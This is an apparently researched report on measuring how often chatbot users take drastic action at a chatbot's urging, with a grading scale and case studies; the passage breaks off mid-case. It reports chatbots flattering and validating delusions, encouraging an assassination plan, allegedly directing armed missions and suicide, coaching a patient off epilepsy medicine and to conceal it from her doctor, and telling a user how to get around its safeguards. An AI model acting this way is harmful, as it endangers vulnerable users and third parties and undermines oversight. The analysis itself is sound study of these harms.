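# How often chatbot users take drastic action at a chatbot's urging

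## The question and the size of the user base

A small number of people have attacked someone, killed themselves or upended their lives after a chatbot encouraged them, including a man who scaled the walls of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. Hundreds of millions of others use chatbots every week without doing anything like this. ChatGPT, probably the most widely used chatbot, had 1.2 billion weekly users by the autumn of 2026. Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, gave that figure in an interview reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

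The rate at which chatbot users take drastic action at a chatbot's urging is a fraction. The numerator is the number of users who took drastic action in line with what a chatbot urged, where drastic action means an act with grave or hard-to-reverse consequences for themselves or others. The denominator is some measure of how many people were using chatbots, and for how long. Companies publish user numbers, but the denominator can be measured in several units, and the choice of unit can change the answer by a factor of more than a thousand for the same set of cases.

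### Chatbots, companion apps and long conversations

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and university economists, describes a chatbot as a statistical model that developers train to generate a text response to a text input. The training usually has two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In the second, developers adjust it towards responses that count as good, for instance by having another model grade its answers and reinforcing those that score well.

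A companion app is a chatbot that its maker offers as company. Replika, which Luka released in November 2017, offers a "friend" in its free version and a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor to those who pay. Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022, lets people talk with characters that they or other users have made, many of them based on fiction or celebrities. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, and most people use it for questions and chores. Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9% of its messages as relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% as games and role play. At the July 2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, those shares equal roughly 340 million and 70 million messages. Their sample left out users who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations and banned accounts, so it is an especially poor guide to teenagers.

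Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It plausibly comes from the second stage of training. People tend to like agreement, so if the grades reflect what people like, training will reward some agreement that the facts do not support.

A wrong answer does limited damage when someone asks a single question, such as whether ice reduces pimples, and then leaves. In a long conversation, the model generates each reply from the earlier messages as well as the latest one. Earlier messages can also be necessary to understand later ones. When Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages by topic, they gave their sorting program the ten preceding messages as context, because a message such as "10 more" makes sense only after a request for something, such as things to do with teenagers. If a user states a false belief and the chatbot agrees, that agreement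 becomes part of the text from which it generates the next reply. After hundreds of messages, the two may have developed ideas that were in neither the first question nor the first answer. OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long sessions, but it does not force users to stop.

The rate at issue here is for undirected conversations, in which neither the chatbot nor the company or person operating it is trying to bring about the act that results. A companion app that plays along with a user's plan may well urge him on, for example, but nobody set it up to produce that plan. The rate does not cover directed persuasion, in which a system or its operator is trying to bring about a chosen act.

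### Why the rate is in dispute

People disagree about how much an AI system could achieve by talking, and both sides cite the fraction of users who take drastic action at a chatbot's urging. Those who doubt the danger point out that more than a billion people talk to chatbots every week, and some of those chatbots agree with nearly anything, yet hardly anyone does anything drastic as a result. They conclude that talk seldom moves people to act.

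Those who worry multiply the same small rate by the number of users. One case per million users per year, across 1.2 billion users, would be 1,200 people a year, and the total grows with the user base. They add that the rate comes from conversations in which nobody was trying to persuade.

### What the user figures count

Registered accounts are the loosest measure because they include everyone who ever signed up, even people who never came back after the first day. The total can only go up, so companies with modest traffic like to use it.

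Weekly users are the people or accounts active at least once in a given week. OpenAI reports this figure for ChatGPT, and IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) collects the company's public statements:

| Date | ChatGPT weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| October 2024 | 250 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
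| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| July 2025 | about 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| End of August 2026 | over 1 billion |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

These are round numbers that OpenAI chose to announce, and they do not quite match its internal records. Chatterji and colleagues, who had access to those records, give almost 350 million for the end of November 2024, more than the 300 million that OpenAI announced in December. They also expect the count to be somewhat higher than the number of real people, because a person counts twice if they use ChatGPT with two email addresses, or on both a phone and a laptop without logging in. These discrepancies don't matter much for the rate, because an error of a sixth in the user base is small compared with the uncertainty in the number of cases.

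A bigger risk is confusing weekly counts with other counts. ChatGPT's app had a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), but at the end of July the service still had fewer than a billion weekly users. On 31 July OpenAI announced more than a billion "active users", as BNN Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). That figure included people who used the company's models through other firms' products. ChatGPT itself passed a billion weekly users a little later, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. Google and Meta each claim about a billion monthly users for their assistants, Gemini and Meta AI, and the Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, rightly warns against comparing those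 totals with OpenAI's. Adding the three totals together would count many people more than once, because many use more than one chatbot.

A weekly count also treats somebody who asks for one recipe the same as somebody who talks to the program for six hours a night. Nobody has fixed a threshold for a heavy user. OpenAI reports that people send about 50% more messages a day six weeks after signing up (relayed by IT之家 in *OpenAI 宣布其 AI 模型触达全球超 10 亿活跃用户和 200 万家企业*, 2026). Chatterji and colleagues found that those who joined earliest send the most messages, and that messages per person had risen for every sign-up period. If harm comes mainly from long conversations, the average over all users understates the rate among heavy users. For example, if every case came from the most active 1% of ChatGPT's users, about 12 million people, their rate would be a hundred times the average.

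ChatGPT's consumer plans handled 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many. The 18 billion messages a week in July 2025 work out to about 26 per weekly user. A conversation is a series of messages between one user and the chatbot, so there are fewer conversations than messages. Conversations can range from two lines to thousands.

A person-year is one person using a chatbot for a year, or two people using it for six months each. Health statistics usually count deaths per 100,000 people per year, so person-years are the unit to use when comparing chatbot users with the general population. Interpolating linearly between the figures in the table gives about 1.6 billion person-years of ChatGPT use from November 2023 to October 2026, with more than 900 million of those in the final twelve months. A handful of cases in early 2024 therefore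 implied a much higher rate than the same number would in 2026.

### Matching the cases to the right users

The man arrested at Windsor Castle had been talking to Replika, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, eleven months after his arrest. Dividing his case by ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would count as unharmed many people who could not have been in his position. Replika had far fewer users, with 2 million in January 2018 and 10 million in January 2023, so the total at the end of 2021 was somewhere in between. These figures include everyone who had ever joined, so the number active in any one week must have been lower. Even with the full 10 million as the denominator, one case is 120 times as large a share of Replika's users as of ChatGPT's.

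Character.AI had 3.5 million daily visitors in January 2024, most of them aged 16 to 30. Its weekly total could have been anywhere from 3.5 million, if the same people came back every day, to 24.5 million, if nobody came twice in a week. Either total is well below ChatGPT's user base, which passed 100 million around the end of 2023. Character.AI's users were also younger and came to talk to characters, so there is little reason to expect them to take drastic action at the same rate as people who want help with a spreadsheet.

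Dividing one attack by the number of users of the attacker's app errs in the other direction and overstates the rate, because the app was chosen for having had a case. Other companion apps also had users in 2021, and their months without an attack belong in the denominator. A sounder method is to choose a class of product and a period first, then count all the cases and all the users within them.

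### One set of cases, several rates

Suppose a service has a steady one billion weekly users, each sending 26 messages a week, and there are 100 cases of drastic action in a year. Suppose also that a typical conversation contains ten messages from the user, since no published average is at hand. All these numbers except the 26 are illustrative.

| Unit | Number in the year | Rate for 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
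| Person-years | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| User-weeks | 52 billion | 1 in 520 million |
| Conversations | about 135 billion | 1 in 1.35 billion |
| Messages | about 1.35 trillion | 1 in 13.5 billion |

Every row is based on the same hundred people. A company that wants to sound reassuring can accurately quote the last row, and a critic can accurately quote the first. The rate per person-year is the better guide to how many people come to harm. The rate per conversation is useful for a narrower purpose, such as estimating how many transcripts a researcher would have to search to find one case.

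Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users in a given week sent messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but that only 0.05% of messages contained them. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The shares of messages are lower because people in a crisis also send ordinary messages, and one alarming message is enough to put a user in the weekly count.

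Converting a weekly rate into a yearly one also needs care. Suicidal thinking can last for months, so the 0.15% in one week may include many of the same people as the 0.15% in the next. The yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they were the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they were different people every week, drawn from a fixed body of users. The weekly figure alone isn't enough to determine where in that range it falls. Attacks and deaths are single events, so weekly counts of them can be added up, and with a stable user base the yearly rate is 52 times the weekly one.

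## What counts as urging and what counts as drastic action

Cases are harder to count than users because two people can read the same chat log and disagree about whether the chatbot's replies count as encouragement. Phoenix Ikner, a student, is accused of killing two people in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and he had used ChatGPT for more than a year beforehand. A victim's widow is suing OpenAI, and she alleges in Joshi (2026), *Complaint*, that the chats "emboldened and encouraged him to carry out the plan". OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", according to Martin (2026), *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

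### Four grades of involvement

Suppose a man suspects his neighbour of poisoning his dog and talks to a chatbot about it. The chatbot could be involved in four ways in whatever he does next.

| Grade | What the chatbot's output does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies facts, instructions or fiction that the user asked for | It explains where the neighbour's land ends |
| Validation | Confirms a belief or plan without proposing an act | It agrees that the neighbour is the poisoner |
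| Encouragement | Urges on an act that the user proposed | He says he will burn down the neighbour's shed, and it tells him to go ahead |
| Direction | Proposes the act or instructs the user to do it | It suggests burning down the shed |

Only encouragement and direction count as urging. Each case gets the highest grade reached by anything the chatbot wrote about the act the user went on to commit, so friendly messages about other topics, such as homework, don't count.

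Jaswant Singh Chail, who climbed into Windsor Castle, told his Replika companion about a plan he already had and it responded with approval, which is encouragement. Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges in a lawsuit that Google's Gemini sent his son on missions, which would be direction. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025. ChatGPT had agreed with him that she was spying on him, which is validation, but the chats he made public contain no talk of killing her, according to CBS News' *Open AI, Microsoft sued over ChatGPT's alleged role*.

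The grades measure how directly the output points to the act, which may be a poor guide to how much it contributed. Telling a frightened man that his mother is plotting against him could do more to cause a killing than telling a determined man that his plan is good. This is a reason to count validation as well. A reason against counting it is that chatbots agree with users so often that nearly any act by a heavy user would follow some agreement.

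Advice on how to carry out an act is also hard to classify. If a user has already decided on the act and asks how to do it, the chatbot's answer counts as information, not urging, even when it recommends one option over another. Studying whether chatbots can talk people into things requires separating urging from help, though this may seem too lenient to the chatbot, since practical help can make an attack possible.

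### Who raised it, what else the chatbot said, and how anyone knows

A chatbot encourages an act that the user raised first, and directs an act that it raised itself. Who raised the act needs to be checked separately for each one, because a chatbot may propose something drastic in a conversation that began with a modest proposal from the user.

It also matters whether the chatbot discouraged the act, since a long log can contain both warnings and urging. Responding to the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Warnings like these weaken the claim that a chatbot pushed consistently in one direction, but any urging elsewhere in the log still counts, so a fair record of a case includes both.

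Full chat logs are the best evidence because they can show that something was never said. Excerpts in a complaint can't show that, and the plaintiff's lawyers chose them. A company that responds with its own excerpts has the opposite incentive. Court findings carry more weight than excerpts from either side, but judges rule on the questions before them, which may not include the chatbot's role. A relative's account may be the only evidence at first, but it is weak evidence of the exact wording, which the grades depend on.

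### When an act is drastic

An act is drastic if someone who knew the relevant facts would expect it to cause grave or hard-to-reverse harm. The test applies at the time of the act, whatever happens afterwards. An armed man has therefore taken drastic action even if police stop him before he reaches his target, while someone who follows a chatbot's recipe and burns down the kitchen through bad luck has not.

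An action can be drastic even if the user doesn't know the relevant facts. For example, stopping a medicine is drastic when every specialist would call it dangerous, even if the patient believes it is safe.

Beliefs and feelings do not count as drastic action, however distressing they are. A woman who comes to think that her chatbot is conscious, and whose family takes her to hospital, has suffered harm without taking drastic action. Most resignations and break-ups do not count either, because people usually recover from them, but giving away one's savings would. The line between these cases is bound to be somewhat arbitrary, so a count that relies heavily on ruined careers deserves less confidence than one made up of attacks, deaths and suicide attempts.

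Finally, the drastic act has to be the one the chatbot urged. If a chatbot tells a man to write his brother an angry letter and he attacks his brother instead, the attack is drastic, but the chatbot did not urge it.

### Four attackers who used a chatbot

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. He had shot himself just before the explosion. Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT to search for information about explosives and firearms, but nothing in their account amounts to urging. He seems to have used the chatbot much as an earlier attacker would have used a search engine.

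The Florida State record is much fuller. The Florida Phoenix, a news site, obtained more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, and Orlando Weekly carried its report. Ikner brought up mass shootings himself. He asked how the media cover them, how Florida treats school shooters and how to operate his weapons, and ChatGPT answered without asking why he wanted to know. In one exchange about ammunition, it asked what he was planning, but only while offering to tailor its advice.

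*Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim* (WBBJ) reports that a local television station that also obtained the logs concluded that ChatGPT appeared to give factual responses. The station found at least one mention of a suicide hotline and no sign that the chatbot had confronted him about his questions. According to the complaint, the hotline message appeared twice, and ChatGPT also advised him to find a therapist. So ChatGPT offered some discouragement, but it concerned suicide and his depression, not an attack.

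The complaint does allege that ChatGPT went beyond giving information and helped convince Ikner that violence can be necessary to bring about change. Yet the messages it quotes at length are answers about media coverage, campus routines and how the country would react to a shooting. Some of the complaint's wording describes Ikner's impressions, such as "what he viewed as encouragement". A lonely person can feel encouraged by a program that helps with his homework and compliments him. That feeling may have mattered a great deal, but the grades apply to the text of the messages.

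The case for validation is stronger. According to CyberScoop's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI Foundation for negligence*, the records show that Ikner used the chatbot to validate or justify violent thoughts. On the published evidence, the Florida State case counts as information and possibly validation, but not urging. Ikner has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 8 June 2027, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*, so more evidence may emerge.

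Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, takes a far harsher view of the same logs. His prosecutors told him that they would be charging ChatGPT with murder if it were a person, Michigan Public reported in *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). He has opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT "aided or abetted" the crime, according to Fortune (2026). Useful information can be a form of aid, so ChatGPT could have aided the crime without urging anything. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. It argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The court could reject that argument without finding any encouragement in the logs.

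In October 2025 Tristan Roberts, who had just turned 18, killed his mother in Prestatyn, Wales. Beforehand he had asked the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to compare two weapons. It refused at first, then answered when he claimed to be writing a book about serial killers. This counts as information rather than direction, because Roberts already had the idea and the chatbot advised him only on means. The reported exchange therefore doesn't support LADbible's headline, *AI bot told teenager to kill own mother with hammer*.

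Rowlands (2026), *Rex –v- Tristan Roberts Sentencing Remarks*, describes weeks of planning, hours of online research and messages on the chat platform Discord in which Roberts said he would kill her. A psychiatrist had found no significant mental disorder that would have substantially affected his behaviour. The remarks never mention a chatbot and contain no hint of urging. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek's answer was irrelevant, because the judge's task was to set a minimum prison term.

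Tumbler Ridge comes closest of the four. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in the British Columbia town. The American magazine Mother Jones later published what it said were her conversations with ChatGPT. CityNews' *'Horrifying'* (2026) summarises the magazine's first report, which does not disclose its sources. According to that report, ChatGPT supplied tactical information once she called her questions hypothetical. It also explained how to phrase requests to avoid its safeguards, and added, "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it."

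That last remark is encouragement, but only to write violent prompts. ChatGPT doesn't tell her to attack anyone in any of the quoted messages. According to the magazine's second report, covered by CityNews in *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026), ChatGPT called an ammunition device she had made "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. The praise is validation, and one could call it encouragement to make weapons. For the attack itself, the excerpts show validation at most.

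This grade could easily change, because the full chat logs might contain something worse than the excerpts, or refusals and warnings that the magazine left out. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the first report, and it refused to give the chat history to the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). It has since lost a bid to keep the logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*).

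British Columbia is also suing OpenAI, but it alleges that the company flagged the conversations and failed to warn police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned the account months before the attack and said that the activity did not meet its threshold for a credible or imminent plan. Failing to report a dangerous user may be a serious fault, but it should not count on a scale that measures what the chatbot told her.

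### An ordinary question about medicine

Bowen Wan's conversations with ChatGPT rank higher on the scale, though they contain none of this violence. Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had epilepsy. In 2025 she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week, nearly 60 times as many as the average ChatGPT user. She died in February 2026 after reducing her seizure medicine, and her parents sued OpenAI that October. None of the reports describes her as delusional. She was losing her job at Amazon, needed a new one to stay in the country, and feared that the medicine was slowing her speech.

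In January 2026, a woman taking epilepsy medication asked ChatGPT about cutting her daily dose by a quarter. ChatGPT replied that this was reasonable and "entirely achievable", according to the Hindustan Times article *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication*, which retells a New York Times review of the logs. She had proposed the cut, so this reply is encouragement. ChatGPT then drew up schedules for reducing the dose further. A lawsuit alleges that one schedule took her to zero in about 25 days and that ChatGPT told her before an appointment not to mention the plan, according to the IBTimes UK article *'Don't Tell Your Doctor'*.

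Neither account makes clear who first suggested stopping the medicine completely. If Wan did, most of the exchange was encouragement. But near the end she asked whether she should start taking it again, and ChatGPT told her, "Maintain 0 mg tomorrow." That instruction to stay off the medicine counts as direction, whoever first suggested stopping.

The New York Times found that Wan raised worries about the reduction at least 158 times. ChatGPT occasionally discouraged her by telling her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but most of the time it did not, according to 105.5 The Dove's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026). When she wrote that she felt a little scared, it told her she had no need to worry.

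The evidence is stronger than a complaint alone, because the newspaper reviewed more than 270,000 messages, but weaker than a court finding. OpenAI called the death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. The company had not yet answered in court at the time of the filing, according to IBTimes UK in *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

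Reducing her medicine counts as drastic action, even though the request looked routine. Her neurologist said he would not have considered lowering the dose for a patient like her, and the medical examiner recorded her death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. Most of those questions are presumably harmless, but a search for violent or suicidal language would miss the dangerous ones.

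### Two, three or eight cases

A strict count includes only acts that a chatbot directed. A count of urging also includes acts that a chatbot encouraged. A loose count includes every incident in which the person had used a chatbot in some relevant way. The table applies all three to the eight incidents above whose grades are clear enough to compare.

| Incident | Highest grade on the public record | Strict | Urging | Loose |
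|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle (Chail) | Encouragement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Las Vegas Cybertruck | Information | No | No | Yes |
| Florida State | Information, possibly validation | No | No | Yes |
| Connecticut (Soelberg) | Validation | No | No | Yes |
| Florida (Gavalas) | Direction, alleged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prestatyn | Information | No | No | Yes |
| Tumbler Ridge | Validation, from unsourced excerpts | No | No | Yes |
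| Seattle epilepsy | Direction, alleged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | | **2** | **3** | **8** |

The loose count is four times the strict one, which shows how much of a disagreement about numbers can come from definitions. The ratio isn't an estimate for chatbot incidents in general, because these eight are included to illustrate the grades.

Counts often include any crime in which the perpetrator used a chatbot. The OECD's *ChatGPT Used to Plan and Execute Florida State University Shooting* (2026), an automatically generated entry in an incident monitor, lists the attack because the gunman used ChatGPT to plan it, which is a sensible policy for a database of AI incidents. Florida goes further in its civil suit against OpenAI. It cites crimes whose perpetrators had consulted ChatGPT and concludes that the product "proactively aids, abets, and promotes dangerous activities", according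 to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). Consulting a chatbot before a crime doesn't show that the chatbot promoted it. So many people use ChatGPT that some of them will commit murder whatever it tells them. A count that includes every such case will also rise as chatbots replace search engines, even if chatbots never urge anyone to do anything.

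The strict count has the opposite fault. It leaves out Chail because he thought of the plan first. A sycophantic chatbot would be expected to do harm by encouraging plans that users already have, so a definition that excludes such cases would make chatbots look safer than they are.

The best rule is to count a case as consequential compliance when a user took drastic action and a chatbot had already encouraged or directed that same act. Cases of validation alone should be counted separately, and cases of information alone should be left out of both counts. A case still counts if the chatbot gave warnings elsewhere in the log. Where the logs are incomplete, the case should get the highest grade that the chatbot's quoted words support and be labeled alleged until full logs or a court finding confirm it. A case also counts even if the user might have acted anyway, because whether the chatbot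 changed the outcome is a separate question that can seldom be answered from the wording of a chat.

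## Users who attacked someone or went where a chatbot sent them

Between 2021 and 2025, four men attacked someone, armed themselves for an attack or set out to meet a woman who did not exist. In each case, a chatbot had first supported the belief or plan behind the man's actions. There is more evidence about some of these men than others. An English judge heard six days of psychiatric testimony about Jaswant Singh Chail, and Thongbue Wongbandue's family gave a reporter his entire short exchange with a Meta chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg posted hours of his ChatGPT conversations online, but lawyers have had to seek the ones from his last days. Nearly everything publicly known about what Google's Gemini wrote to Jonathan Gavalas comes from his father's lawsuit.

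### Jaswant Singh Chail

Chail was 19 in 2021, lonely and living at home. His twin sister had left for university, his grandmother had died, and his attempts to join the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police had failed. He had begun to see himself as a Sith, a villain from the Star Wars films. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) concluded that Chail was also depressed and probably autistic.

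Press accounts differ on whether he had decided to kill the Queen before he told the chatbot. Gizmodo reported from the court hearing that he began to form a plan only after the bot encouraged him. The New Daily (2023) reported that he had thought about it since adolescence and had told only the bot.

The judge's chronology settles the order of events, although Chail gave several dates for when he began planning. In his journal he claimed to have been planning since his early schooldays, but he also wrote that he would remove the parts where he was lying. He told one psychiatrist that he had planned for two or three months, and another that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians. He also admitted applying for some of the jobs to get close to the royal family.

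Hilliard accepted that last account. Chail was searching online for "Sandringham Christmas" by September, and he bought the crossbow on 9 November. He did not join Replika until 2 December, so in every account he gave, he had the plan before he started using the chatbot.

He created a companion, Sarai, on Replika and had thousands of sexually explicit chats with it in the 23 days before his arrest, according to BreakingNews.ie. On 5 December he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 13 December he asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional, and it said no. On 17 December he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. Sarai told him "that's very wise" and said it thought he could do it, even at Windsor, Gizmodo reported. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that he could.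 He booked a train to Windsor the same day.

Sarai sometimes objected to Chail dying. When he said on 11 December that he would probably die in the attempt, it told him that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. When he wrote on Christmas Eve that he would die the next day, Sarai replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death. In the extracts that Hilliard cites, the chatbot never objects to the Queen's death.

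On Christmas morning a police officer found Chail in the private grounds of the castle. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen, and he dropped the loaded crossbow when the officer drew a taser. Two months later he told police that he had already changed his mind by then, because he remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted this explanation, which would mean that the chatbot that encouraged the attack also helped to end it. But the explanation comes from Chail himself, and it is hard to reconcile with what he told the officer.

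Three psychiatrists testified about Chail's state of mind. Two had treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, and thought he had been psychotic, meaning he had lost contact with reality. The third, Nigel Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought that Chail had been isolated and depressed but had known he was talking to a program. Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day, and perhaps as early as September, and that he believed he was communicating with an angel through the app. But the judge also found that the idea of killing the Queen "was not itself a product of mental illness", because Chail had it before he fell ill.

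The experts disagreed less about the chatbot's role. Dr Brown, one of the Broadmoor psychiatrists, thought Chail's state of mind would have made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Blackwood thought its supportive programming may have reinforced Chail's intentions. Hilliard did not rule on how much difference the chatbot made. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, beginning in hospital, with a further five years on licence.

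This case's grade is encouragement, and the evidence for it is better than in any other case of its kind. The chatbot can't have given Chail the idea or led him to buy the weapon. It may have affected when he went, and it may have made dying more attractive, since he told Dr Brown that joining Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg

Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, was unwell long before conversations with ChatGPT came to dominate his life. According to Legal Newsline's summary of his estate's lawsuit against OpenAI, his mental health deteriorated during a divorce in 2018. He then lived with his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut, and struggled with alcohol.

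The conversations ran for months on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and that the lawsuits describe as deliberately sycophantic. Soelberg uploaded several hours of video in which he scrolls through the chats, so some of the most striking replies can be seen outside the excerpts that lawyers chose. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes ChatGPT telling him in these videos that he was not mentally ill, that people were conspiring against him and that he had a divine purpose. He and the chatbot also professed love for each other.

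In July 2025 Soelberg came to suspect his mother, Adams. She was annoyed when he switched off a printer that blinked as he walked past. ChatGPT told him that the printer was tracking his movements and that her reaction was "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset", according to a Wall Street Journal report repeated by WRGA News. It also prompted him to test whether she was a spy.

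He later claimed that Adams and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's air vents. ChatGPT replied, "Erik, you're not crazy," and added that his mother's involvement would make the betrayal worse.

On 5 August 2025 police found Soelberg and Adams dead at their home. Soelberg had killed Adams and then himself. Adams was 83 and, according to her estate, had never used ChatGPT.

Both estates are suing OpenAI. Adams's executor filed first, in a California state court, and also named Microsoft. Collins and colleagues reported that this was the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide rather than a suicide. The executor alleges that ChatGPT never suggested that Adams's son speak to a mental health professional. OpenAI did not address the merits of the claims, but said it would review the filings and was training ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.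 It had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August, partly to reduce sycophancy.

Soelberg's estate sued in federal court at the end of December. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss that suit because of the state case, but he refused on 13 April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is a different question from whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's, and he did not decide either one.

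Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, a page by the law firm acting for Soelberg's estate, alleges, more seriously, that ChatGPT first confirmed his suspicions and soon began suggesting new delusions. Inventing an enemy goes further than validating a user's suspicions, but the four-grade scale puts both below urging unless the chatbot proposes a drastic act. The test of his mother was a proposal, but hardly a drastic one.

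The grade is therefore validation, since the public chats contain nothing specific about him killing Adams or himself. It is provisional because OpenAI declined to give Adams's estate the full chat history, and any urging would most likely be in the chats from the final days.

### Jonathan Gavalas

Joel Gavalas blames Gemini for the delusions of his son, a 36-year-old from Florida, and sued Google on 4 March 2026. No court has ruled on the son's mental state before he became absorbed in the chatbot. Everything in the next three paragraphs is the father's allegation unless another source is given.

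The dangerous part of the exchange lasted weeks. Gemini took on a persona that called itself his wife and addressed him as "my king", according to Insurance Business' *Google sued over killer AI claims*. It encouraged him to believe that it was sentient, that it could one day occupy a humanoid robot and that they would eventually be together in a virtual world. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* adds that Gemini convinced him he had been chosen to lead a war to free it from "digital captivity". It also told him that he was under federal investigation and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset, which gave him a reason to distrust someone who might have helped.

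Gemini then sent him on missions. On 29 September 2025 he drove for 90 minutes to a place near Miami International Airport. There he was to intercept a robot, stage a "catastrophic accident" and destroy all records and witnesses, O'Brien (2026) reported. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google Gemini Wrongful Death 2026* (2026) describes the missions as armed and dates them from 29 September to 1 October.

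Accounts of the complaint differ on why nobody was hurt. In one, Gavalas gave up because the truck he was waiting for never came, while Fine Day Radio reported that he turned back after Gemini warned him of surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security. Both could be true. Gemini then encouraged him to leave his body in order to join it, and he killed himself on 2 October. His father found him days later.

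Google responded that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to crisis hotlines multiple times, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026). The company also promised to review the claims and improve its safeguards with mental health experts. As of April 2026, it had not filed an answer in court. The father also alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times for sensitive queries and that no person ever looked at it. BroBible's *Father Of Florida Man Sues Google, Blames Gemini AI Chatbot* reports that Google disputes this.

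The company's reply and the father's main allegations could both be true, since a chatbot can recommend a hotline in one message and a mission in another. The part of the log where the story began could change the grade. If Gavalas had asked for a spy thriller and proposed the airport himself, Gemini would have encouraged the mission rather than directed it. For now, the grade for both the armed trip and the suicide is alleged direction, and the two acts count as one case because they involve the same user.

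### Thongbue Wongbandue

Wongbandue, a retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey, had a stroke in 2017 and never recovered the focus he needed to work. By early 2025, aged 76, he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked him a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed what happened next from the family's account and the chat transcript.

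He used the chatbot far less than the other three men did. The full transcript of his conversations is about a thousand words long. He talked on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta itself had created. The conversations began when he typed the letter "T", apparently by accident, and the chatbot's replies were flirtatious from then on.

The order of the proposals matters for the grade. Wongbandue first suggested that the chatbot, Billie, visit him. Billie later said it had feelings for him "beyond just sisterly love", and he tried to slow things down. It then proposed coming to New Jersey that weekend. He put that off and offered to visit instead, and it replied that it could leave its apartment door unlocked. He had told it about his stroke and his confusion.

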